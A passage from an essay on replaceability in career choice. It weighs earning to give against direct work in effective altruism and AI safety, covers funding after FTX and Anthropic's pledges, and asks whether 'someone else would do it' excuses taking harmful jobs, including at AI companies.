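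Koehler and colleagues treated earning to give as a displaced candidate's fallback, which could mean taking a moderately paid job and donating 10% of the salary. On $60,000 a year, that comes to $18,000 over three years. In the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, the median value of a second choice for a junior post was $95,000. If that figure also covers three years, a runner-up who falls back on donating achieves about a fifth of what they would have achieved in the job. MacAskill's third premise would then be roughly right for that runner-up, but badly wrong for one who soon gets a similar job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

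In 2025 a nonprofit that runs a directory of people looking for high-impact work proposed that organisations make the second outcome more common by sharing their top rejected candidates, who had got far in a hiring round and often reached the final stage. Some organisations already linked to the directory in their rejection emails to finalists, and the directory listed more than 200 such candidates from over 40 organisations.

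The nonprofit had not heard of any hires that came specifically from this feature. That is weak evidence of failure, because most of the candidates had joined only that year and news of a hire often takes months or years to reach the directory's staff. But it means we can't yet use the directory to estimate how often a finalist gets a comparable job.

If the proposal works, finalists will find good work sooner, which raises d, but organisations will also find it easier to fill a post when their first choice declines, which raises p. These effects push in opposite directions for someone deciding whether to accept an offer. In his 2017 talk, Todd suggested asking the people in charge of hiring what the next-best candidate would do otherwise. They may well know, since finalists often mention their other offers.

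## Are effective altruism and AI safety short of people or of money?

A rejected finalist who donates instead does good only if the money funds something that other donors would not have funded. The same assumption is the fourth premise of MacAskill's argument for earning to give.

Money is easier to replace than work in one respect, because another donor's dollar buys exactly as much as yours, while the next-best candidate for a job is usually a little worse than the person who gets it. For donations, v2 therefore equals v1 in the formula for counterfactual impact, and the value of a donation is v1 − p(v1 − d), where p is the chance that another donor would have filled the gap and d is the good that donor's money does elsewhere because you filled it first.

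Suppose a $100,000 donation would do 10 units of good at a charity, and a foundation has an 80% chance of covering the shortfall if you don't give. If the foundation's next-best grant would do 6 units with the same money, your donation is worth 10 − 0.8 × (10 − 6), or 6.8 units. If the foundation has no other good grant to make and the money sits in its account for years, that money might do only 1 unit of good, and your donation is worth 2.8. If no other donor would fund the charity, your donation is worth the full 10.

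The premise is therefore close to true for a cause that can use far more money than anyone will give it. Todd's example, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), is cash transfers to the world's poorest people. The premise is much weaker when a rich funder shares your priorities, as in AI safety in 2015. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. Open Philanthropy then added $1 million, the amount it estimated would fund the remaining high-quality proposals. If a private donor had given $100,000 to the same round, Open Philanthropy would probably have given $100,000 less.

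### Comparing a year of work with a year of donations

In his 2015 post, Todd called a cause talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a particular skill would achieve much more than adding money equal to that worker's salary. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) instead defined an organisation as talent-constrained if people who could take a job there would typically contribute more to it by working there than by earning to give, and as funding-constrained if the reverse were true.

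The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a job pays $80,000, and a year of good work in it is worth as much to the field as $200,000 in extra donations, after allowing for whoever else would have done it. The work is worth two and a half times the salary, so the field is talent-constrained by the 2015 definition. By the later definition, the answer depends on how much the candidate could donate instead. A teacher who could donate $10,000 a year should take the job, but a trader who could donate $400,000 should keep trading and donate.

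80,000 Hours noted a related problem in a footnote. If one charity needs a chief operating officer and another needs an equally valuable community organiser, the second looks more talent-constrained only because community organisers couldn't have earned much elsewhere. The later definition is still better for choosing a career, because the alternative to taking a job is donating what you can afford, which may be unrelated to the job's salary. But under that definition, the same field can be talent-constrained for most people and funding-constrained for a few high earners.

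An organisation can also lack both people and money, or neither. 80,000 Hours imagines one with a simple programme that would be easy to expand if it had more staff, but the staff it needs are expensive and hard to find. More money and more applicants would both help it. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported that neither was their main problem. They may have lacked managers, or a clear enough plan to know what new staff should do.

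### Why money does not quickly turn into people

A charity can be short of people even when it has money to spare. It can offer higher salaries, but a rise that attracts one new person usually has to go to everyone else too. In 80,000 Hours' example, an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If they all earned $100,000, the wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the new employee costs $210,000. And the rise may attract nobody, since people who choose a job for the good it does tend to care less about pay.

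In 2015 Todd thought higher salaries would do little for AI safety research because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested in the subject.

Funders have more trouble buying trust. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when someone pays for work that is hard to check and the worker has different aims. 80,000 Hours gives the example of paying ordinary computer scientists, who don't care about existential risks, to study the dangers of AI. The researchers can only guess which questions the funder thinks matter, and the funder can hardly tell good progress from bad from day to day. Malaria nets are easier to fund because a donor can count them. In practice, the funder of AI safety research hires only people who already share the aim. Once they all have jobs, extra money achieves much less.

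These obstacles slow funders down, but they don't stop them from using money to bring more people into the field. AI safety has far more full-time workers than in 2017, and most of them needed someone to pay them.

### From scarce money to unspent money

Effective altruism began with the question of where to donate, and many early members joined through groups that encouraged people to give. Todd thought this had biased them towards looking for funding gaps, and therefore towards finding them. One forum post had argued that 50–80% of people in the movement should earn to give in the long run, mainly because the Against Malaria Foundation needed only a couple of staff to spend millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked this charity precisely because it lacked money. The post would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had used GiveWell itself as its example.

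Todd also expected money to become less scarce. Many people who were earning to give had only just started their careers, and he estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy was giving away several tens of millions of dollars a year and would have to raise that to well over $400 million to use up the $8 billion it might eventually have. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of skilled workers as fast. He still recommended earning to give to people who were an excellent fit for a very lucrative job or extremely unsure which cause to support. He also recommended it to people who were already doing well at it, or who would give up part of their income but not change career.

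Many readers took "talent-constrained" to mean that the movement had room for any able person. The 2018 post tried to correct this. AI safety needed people with particular combinations of skills, such as machine learning researchers who understood the risks, or operations managers who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. When a combination is rarer, the shortage is worse and fewer people can relieve it. A typical employer accepts 1–10% of applicants, so one that is three times as keen to hire still accepts only 3–30%. By the time of the post, some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best apart.

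In February 2019 an anonymous applicant wrote on the EA Forum about applying for 20 jobs in the movement over 12 months and receiving no offers. The applications alone had taken seven or eight weeks of full-time work. One person's account doesn't show how common the experience was, but it is what we would expect from 80,000 Hours' acceptance rates. With a 5% chance of getting each job, someone who applies for 20 has a 36% chance of getting none.

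In his 2020 interview with Koehler, Todd divided the movement's history into three stages. The movement was short of money in the first stage and of people with the right skills in the second. In the third, it mainly lacked the organisational capacity to use either, particularly leaders and managers who could direct new staff.

Money then grew much faster than the number of people. In 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes the movement favours, and that this total had grown by 37% a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 engaged members, and that number was growing by 10–20% a year. The committed money came to about $6 million per member. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, or about 1% of the total. For a new donor, this is close to the case in which the foundation's money stays unspent in its account.

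### FTX

More than a third of Todd's $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known example of earning to give. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps $1 billion. The fund had committed about $160 million by September. FTX went bankrupt in November, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

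Some charities lost grants they were expecting, and others had to worry about returning money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim its past gifts. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought much of the Future Fund's money was open to such claims, especially if the recipient hadn't spent it. Some organisations returned their grants voluntarily, and Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main projects, repaid money in a settlement.

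The effect on careers is harder to measure. By one forum commenter's recollection, the Future Fund roughly doubled the money available for AI safety for a few months, and many people gave up earning to give to start new organisations. When the money disappeared, more people were competing for about as much funding as before. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly career changes they would not have made without FTX, but nobody seems to have counted them.

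People who switched careers in early 2022 because AI safety was talent-constrained were right about the field at the time, but their careers would outlast the funding boom. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2018 that organisations describe their needs over the next year or so, while people building up skills should think 5 to 20 years ahead.

### AI safety funding since 2023

After FTX collapsed, AI safety depended mostly on money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Todd estimated in early 2025 that the foundation, which gives through Coefficient Giving, provided over half of the field's philanthropic funding. Many organisations received about 80% of their budget from it.

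Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research went from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. In late November 2025, the team responsible had three grant investigators, who find projects, assess them and recommend which to fund. The 2025 total comes to about $47 million per investigator, or about $23,000 for each hour of a normal working year.

One of the organisation's own grantmakers reported that the team had tripled in size over the year, that its grants had grown almost in proportion, and that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. A shortage of money would have prevented the extra staff from increasing the grants so much, and a shortage of good projects should have lowered the quality of the grants. The figures therefore suggest that a bigger team could have made many of these grants earlier. But the claim about quality is the team's own judgement,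 and most of the grants were too recent to have produced results.

The same grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. This figure is widely repeated, but it is an insider's rough count. A colleague also objected that we learn little about whether more grantmakers would help from comparing their number with the number of people already in the field. It would be better to compare it with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them, but nobody knows that number.

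The sums have grown since then. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026, plus money from dozens of other donors it advises. The $1 billion covers all of its AI grants, including policy, so it isn't directly comparable with the $140 million for technical research.

### Anthropic's shares

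An even larger amount may come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. All seven of its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They seem to have first mentioned this in passing in a video in December 2024, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeated it in writing in January 2026. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a *Forbes* estimate of the founders' stakes and Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion at the time. Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

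Anthropic has since gone public, selling shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). At that price, the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion, about 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The company and its employees have also promised shares.

| Source | Estimated value | When charities might receive it |
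|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Founders cannot sell some of their shares for up to a year, and can withdraw their pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
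| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |

Hardly any of this money has reached a charity. Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing documents, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but many of them may put their donations into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money on. More than a third of such accounts in the US make no grants in a given year.

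The money is not reserved for AI safety, either. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says that its own safety research will stay inside the company, and suggests that the fund might help workers harmed by AI, donate to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that global health and animal welfare charities also hope for donations. Still, many of the donors have links to effective altruism and work at a company that presents itself as concerned with safety. If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Good Ventures expected to give to AI in 2026.

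Ordinary employees' pledges are also very large by the standards of earning to give. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff take part in its donation programme. If they account for the whole $23 billion, they have pledged nearly $9 million each on average, before any company contribution. Someone who donates $50,000 a year would need more than 170 years to match that average.

### Senior people and grantmakers

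Many people in AI safety conclude that the field is no longer short of money. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker regularly saw the organisation reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them properly. In its review of 2024, the organisation admitted that it had been too slow to increase its spending on technical research, partly because it had trouble hiring qualified senior staff. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, found a similar shortage of senior researchers to supervise junior ones.

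Funders hire grantmakers slowly, even though plenty of bright people would probably like the job, and take a long time to let new staff decide for themselves. Coefficient Giving's staff explain that a grantmaker's mistakes are serious and hard for a busy manager to catch, whereas a manager can review a researcher's work before it goes out. One of these grantmakers thought that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. If so, the shortage is partly due to the funder's caution rather than a lack of suitable applicants.

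A grantmaker also can't claim credit for all the money they hand out, because most of it would otherwise go to charity later. Suppose an additional investigator brings $40 million of grants forward by a year, and a year's delay would make those grants 10% less valuable. The investigator has added the equivalent of $4 million. If the next-best candidate would have done 80% as well, the counterfactual impact of the person hired is $800,000, or 2% of the money they handled. That is still far more than most people could donate in a year, but the 10% and the 80% are guesses.

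### Money for advocacy and unpopular work

For some work, donations are much harder to replace. US law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding political campaigns and severely limits their support for lobbying. Individuals can give to both, and to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. On this view, research charities have plenty of money, but groups that lobby for AI regulation are still short of it.

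Good Ventures also chooses not to fund some work that it legally could. By early 2025 it had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coefficient Giving has urged other donors to fill such gaps. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

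Not every unfunded organisation is a good use of a donor's money, though. A foundation may turn a group down because of legal or reputational constraints, in which case the group may be an excellent use of someone else's money. It may also have reviewed the group's work and found it weak. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which happened. Coefficient Giving's estimate covers only projects that its staff would recommend, so it doesn't apply to groups they consider ineffective.

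New money is also reaching political work. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. By March, Anthropic employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians who favour regulation. Anthropic says the shares in its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but employees can spend their own money as they like.

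They are less likely to fund groups that want to stop or slow companies like theirs. Transformer expects little of the new money to reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Some organisations also cannot accept it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to stay independent. A donor with no connection to the industry is therefore harder to replace at both organisations.

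### Organisations that can use people and money

A third group thinks the real shortage is of organisations able to put people and money to work. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that colleagues felt more constrained by evaluating or creating new opportunities than by directing money to them. They spend much of their time finding people to start new projects. This is close to Todd's third stage and is one reason some people argue that AI safety needs more founders.

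The problem extends beyond AI safety. Even GiveDirectly, whose cash transfers Todd used as an example of almost unlimited room for money, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers. Pollard reports that the charity offers them phones for about $15 each, and that in 2026 it secured investments to build a supply chain that could provide many more.

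One proposal is to pay for results instead of choosing who should produce them. In 1996 the Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-passenger craft to space twice within two weeks. By 2004, 26 teams had spent over $100 million competing for it. A similar prize in AI safety could attract people grantmakers have never heard of. But anyone can check whether a craft has reached space, and it is much harder to specify in advance what would count as making an AI system safe. Prizes may suit narrower goals, such as reproducing an important result or building a tool that meets a published standard.

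This explanation overlaps with the first, since organisations are made up largely of people, and the people they lack are often managers. The difference matters most to junior applicants. Another good applicant helps immediately if existing organisations are short of junior staff, but only lengthens the queue if nobody has time to supervise new people. A donation that arrives before anyone has a plan for it also has to wait.

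### Choosing between a job and earning to give

Suppose someone has an offer from an AI safety nonprofit but could instead keep an ordinary job and donate $50,000 a year. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, the average gap between an employer's first- and second-choice candidates was worth about $30,000 a year for a junior post and $150,000 a year for a senior one, assuming the job lasts three years. These figures are a rough guide because not all respondents were hiring for AI safety, and they leave out whatever the displaced candidate does next.

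Donations to a research charity that Good Ventures already supports may be worth much less than $50,000, because Good Ventures might have filled the funding gap anyway and has more money than its staff can easily give away. If p is 0.8 and d is half of v1, the donations are worth $30,000, the same as the junior job, so the choice depends on personal fit and what the person would learn. A senior candidate should almost certainly take the job, and someone who could become a good grantmaker has an even stronger case for direct work.

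By Coefficient Giving's estimate, the donations could be worth $100,000 to $250,000 if they went to advocacy that Good Ventures can't fund. That is several times the value of the junior job and about equal to that of the senior one. Earning to give is then the better option for many people, as long as they are willing to find out which advocacy groups are good. Giving to a well-known research charity doesn't have this advantage.

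If the field lacks organisations, neither an extra junior employee nor an extra $50,000 achieves much straight away. Learning to manage people or run projects is then worth more than the work someone does in their first year. They could learn this in AI safety or at an ordinary company, where they could also donate or save in the meantime.

I find the evidence for a shortage of grantmakers and experienced managers the most convincing, but it concerns relatively few people.

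The case for funding advocacy is also strong because Good Ventures faces legal limits, although the estimate of its size comes from an organisation that is seeking donors. Most recent graduates cannot make the choice based only on a general claim about the field.

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who came up with the example of the retiring surgeon and now works in biosecurity, argued for donating before any Anthropic money arrived, because a gift of $100,000 that would increase funding by 9% that year might increase it by only 1% the next. Most Anthropic employees can't yet give away the bulk of their shares, so his argument applies to people with savings until at least spring 2027. It is a poor reason to start earning to give now, since a new earner would make most of their donations after that.

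The money also might not appear. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned IPOs. Much of the existing money depends on the same companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

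After such a crash, AI safety could be short of money again, as it was after FTX collapsed, and donors whose income doesn't depend on AI would be much harder to replace. Another of Chen's respondents thought this might not matter, because funding would be much less valuable if AI had stalled. But AI research could continue despite a crash in share prices, and people who had left other careers for AI safety would still need salaries.

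## Does replaceability excuse taking a job that may do harm?

Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars to charity, but they earn that money by building a technology that some of them think could kill everyone. MacAskill's 2013 paper also considers donors whose jobs do harm. He argues that it is often better to earn to give in a morally controversial career than in a harmless one that pays less, and calls this the Strong Claim.

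He calls work "morally controversial" if people typically have a strong moral reason to avoid it that doesn't depend on its overall results. His examples include jobs at petrochemical companies, in the arms industry, and in trading that makes wheat prices more volatile and so hurts the poor. He does not defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man or a child trafficker.

### MacAskill's petrochemical engineer

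Suppose Sophie's best-paid offer is an engineering job at a petrochemical company that contributes to climate change. If she turns it down, another engineer will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. Since Sophie cares about emissions and the typical applicant doesn't, she might even find ways to reduce them. MacAskill thinks the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation, because they might benefit from her donations and would lose nothing.

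He gives two conditions, either of which can make such a job acceptable:

- *Nobody ends up worse off.* The engineer meets this condition if her replacement would have caused at least as much harm to the same people. MacAskill compares her to Jim, in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting one who would have died anyway. Even Williams, who used the case to criticise utilitarianism, thought Jim should probably shoot.
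- *The harm is a side effect.* A wheat trader makes different trades from her replacement, so she changes who gets hurt. MacAskill thinks this can be acceptable if she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would have done, her donations must do much more good than the harm.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

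A job might also violate your integrity, even if taking it harms nobody. In another of Williams's cases, a chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, who is deeply opposed to such weapons. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. MacAskill grants that George has a reason to refuse, but thinks many graduates have no such commitment to avoiding finance or oil. Others may have a commitment that rests on a mistake. If a climate campaigner objects to oil companies only because they damage the climate, and she could do more to protect it by working for one, he thinks she should drop the objection. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

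### Killing someone who would have died anyway

In the 2015 post that warned readers against ignoring direct harm, 80,000 Hours objected that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. MacAskill could reply that shooting first does no good, whereas Jim saves 19 people. But if somebody pays you to shoot first and you donate the money, the victim is no worse off than if the hitman had fired, and the recipient of the donation is better off. The killing then appears to meet MacAskill's first condition.

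He also rules it out because a morally sensitive person probably couldn't do the job, and because it would bring earning to give into disrepute. *If you want to do the most good*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre post that reported his change of mind about earning to give, rejects both reasons. On the first, it replies that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good, and that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. On the second, it replies that bankers also had a poor reputation after the 2008 financial crisis. The post concludes that replaceability could justify any job unless we have some independent way to tell controversial careers from reprehensible ones.

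In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that the difference is whether the work violates people's rights. Replaceability could then excuse a banker who contributes indirectly to some harm, but not a hitman. The post's author replied with a case of ten hitmen who each give the same victim a tenth of a lethal dose of poison. No single dose would kill him, but all ten hitmen still act reprehensibly.

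Adding an eleventh hitman makes the example a problem for counterfactual reasoning itself, because any one of them could now stay at home and the victim would still die. Each hitman therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they kill him.

MacAskill has since co-written a more cautious article, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. It advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even if they seem to do more good than harm overall, though it still accepts Schindler as an exception. It reports a rough impression from the philosophical literature that many people would accept serious harm or a violation of someone's rights only if the benefits were about 100 times larger. If the harm is a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough.

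The article also lists harms that replacement doesn't cancel out. A harmful job may gradually change your character, and your example may encourage people who won't donate anything to take similar jobs. Taking the job may also damage the reputation of any movement you belong to. The person who would otherwise have had it has no connection to your movement, so they couldn't have done the same damage. In 2013 MacAskill treated the risk to character as a practical problem and suggested announcing your plan to donate so publicly that it would be embarrassing to abandon it.

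### How much of the harm is added?

In the petrochemical example, MacAskill assumes that p is 1 and that Sophie is no better at producing petrochemicals than the next-best candidate. Neither assumption fits well with the rest of his paper. He says controversial jobs can pay more because fewer people want them, so the company might not find someone else at the same salary. He also assumes that a charity picks the better doctor, so a petrochemical company should be able to pick the better engineer.

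The formula for counterfactual impact also works for harm, entered as a negative number. Suppose Sophie would do 10 units of harm in the job and the next-best candidate would do 9. For now, the table leaves out Sophie's donations and her best alternative.

| Situation | v1 | v2 | p | d | Counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else would certainly take the job | −10 | −9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
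| The post has a one in four chance of staying empty | −10 | −9 | 0.75 | 0 | −3.25 |
| The displaced candidate also does harm elsewhere | −10 | −9 | 0.75 | −6 | −7.75 |
| Sophie halves the harm, and the displaced candidate does none | −5 | −9 | 0.75 | 0 | +1.75 |

In the second row, Sophie adds more than three times as much harm as she would if, as MacAskill assumes, someone else were certain to take the job in her place. In the third, she adds nearly eight times as much, because the engineer she displaces goes to work for another polluting company.

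Her donations can still outweigh this harm, but only the extra money counts. Suppose her donations would do 20 units of good if she takes the petrochemical job and 15 if she takes a harmless job that pays less. The difference is 5, so the petrochemical job is better by 4 units in the first row and by 1.75 in the second, but worse by 2.75 in the third.

The last row is Schindler's strategy. It works in theory, but Schindler ran the factory, and an ordinary engineer who deliberately did half the work would probably lose the job.

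### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Many people use the same reasoning about jobs that make AI systems more capable. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, faster progress leaves less time to prevent one. But several companies are racing to build it, and each has far more applicants than openings. If you refuse a job, they argue, the company will hire someone almost as good who probably worries less about safety. It will then build the same model at about the same time, with one fewer employee who might notice a danger and speak up.

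A commenter replying to Ellen (2024), *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes roughly this case and thinks it probably justifies even jobs unrelated to safety. The commenter adds that colleagues would find a warning from an engineer harder to dismiss than one from the safety team, whose job is to worry.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes an anonymous adviser who makes a different argument. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the number by only 1/6,000. The adviser is claiming that v1 is small, whether or not anyone would replace you. But a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. If all this work together raised the chance of killing eight billion people by one percentage point, an equal share would be about 13,000 expected deaths. One extra person probably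 adds less than an equal share, and the adviser thought that what they learned would help safety more than their work would add to the harm. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument but is wary of it, because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

80,000 Hours doesn't think the argument from replaceability is very strong either. A job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so an extra worker probably increases how much work they get done.

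We can roughly estimate how much work a company would lose if you turned down its offer or resigned. Suppose you would stay for three years and the next-best candidate would do 85% as much. If you decline the offer and that person starts immediately, the company loses 15% of 36 months, or 5.4 months of your work. If you already work there and resign, and the company takes four months to find a successor, it loses 8.8 months of your work over the next three years. At a company with 1,000 equally productive researchers, losing 8.8 months of one person's work would delay the company by about six hours.

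These numbers are only illustrative, and a refusal by someone who could lead an important project would matter far more. Refusals by junior staff may soon matter less, because AI may be able to do some of their work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern".

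The calculation also covers only one company. The next-best candidate for a job at an AI company may well have an offer from another one. If you take the job, that person works for the rival, and the industry employs both of you. If you refuse, that person takes the job instead, and the industry has one fewer worker unless the rival hires someone else. This matches the third row of the table, where most of the harm is additional. The claim that someone else would do your job is therefore a weak excuse when AI companies compete for the same people.

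### Which jobs at AI companies does 80,000 Hours recommend?

80,000 Hours' verdict on working at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs there are among the best for reducing catastrophic risks, particularly in safety research, some kinds of policy work, and security teams that prevent model theft. Staff in these jobs can use better models and more computing power than outside researchers.

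Most other jobs mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding these jobs, which range from research on larger models to marketing and human resources, unless you trust the leadership enough to feel "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It also says you have a strong common-sense reason not to do work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it. It advises anyone who does join to keep friends outside the company and be financially ready to quit.

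Ellen thinks even the safety jobs do net harm, because researchers can't invent ways to contain AI systems as fast as other engineers make them more complex, and because methods for controlling a model also help the company sell it. Managers can move safety staff to other work. A visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

80,000 Hours disagreed in a reply to Ellen's post, saying that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Its article, which it updated substantially later that year, says much the same but with many warnings. Ellen doubted that people who find these vacancies through the organisation's job board read the article first. That matters more now that the board focuses further on AI. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare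 and climate change (80,000 Hours, *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026).

The two sides agree that safety research can speed up AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This method made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk overall and Ellen thinks it doesn't, but neither offers a measurement.

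They also disagree about whether to consider one person's refusal or a whole community's. The commenter who defended these jobs pointed out that if you refuse, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take your place, and the company will still look responsible. Ellen would prefer that outcome. If a whole community refused and said why, the companies would find it harder to look responsible, and outsiders would see that many experts considered the work dangerous. The commenter may be right about the effect of one applicant refusing, and Ellen may be right about the effect of a few hundred refusing.

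*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, also tells engineers not to join the companies, whose work it calls "net irresponsible". Its author doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds substantially. But someone who makes so little difference to safety may make equally little difference to the danger. The post partly answers this objection by arguing that building a safe superintelligence takes far more resources than building one that merely works.

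### People who stayed and people who left

The best-known recent defence of taking such a job is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* by Joe Carlsmith, who left Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in November 2025 to help Anthropic decide how its model Claude should behave. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he doesn't think medical or economic benefits currently justify that risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway.

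Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may be replaceable, but he works there because he thinks he personally is not. He believes his background makes him especially suited to the job. These views are compatible but need different evidence. He supports the first by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic. That industry seems worse to him, though he admits the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. The second depends on his own best alternative, and one commenter thought he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty.

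In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned and challenged this reasoning. He asked other researchers whether they should simply keep working "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

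Anthropic may have lost only a few months of work when Coxon left, but his successor would not have written his post, which had over 115 million views within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares. On MacAskill's strong claim, the money Coxon could have donated counts against resigning. But giving up the shares made him more credible, since he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises. We don't know whether the publicity did any good. Fortune (2026) quotes one critic who expected it to produce "terrible policy" and another who noted that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing.

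Governments use the same argument as companies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Engineers, companies and countries can each be right that stopping alone would achieve little. Each of the eleven hitmen is likewise right that staying at home alone would not save the victim, but the victim would live if any two of them stayed at home.

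Carlsmith considered whether Anthropic should stop because it would want every company to stop. He decided it should not, because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does. He therefore supports enforceable limits on every company, and thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even without them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An engineer who signed that request and stayed in the job could consistently believe that resigning alone would change little but a rule binding every company would change a great deal.

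## How replaceable were AI safety researchers?

An engineer who decides against making AI systems more capable may consider safety research instead. How much difference that would make depends partly on whether someone else would have taken the job and how well they would have done it. It also depends on whether someone else would have found the same result anyway, and how much later, a question that also came up with David Nalin's treatment for cholera.

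A researcher's job and their research can differ in how replaceable they are. A laboratory may fail to replace a researcher who resigns, while a rival publishes the result they were working towards a month later. Or a university may quickly hire someone equally able who works on a different problem, so that nobody makes the original researcher's discovery for years.

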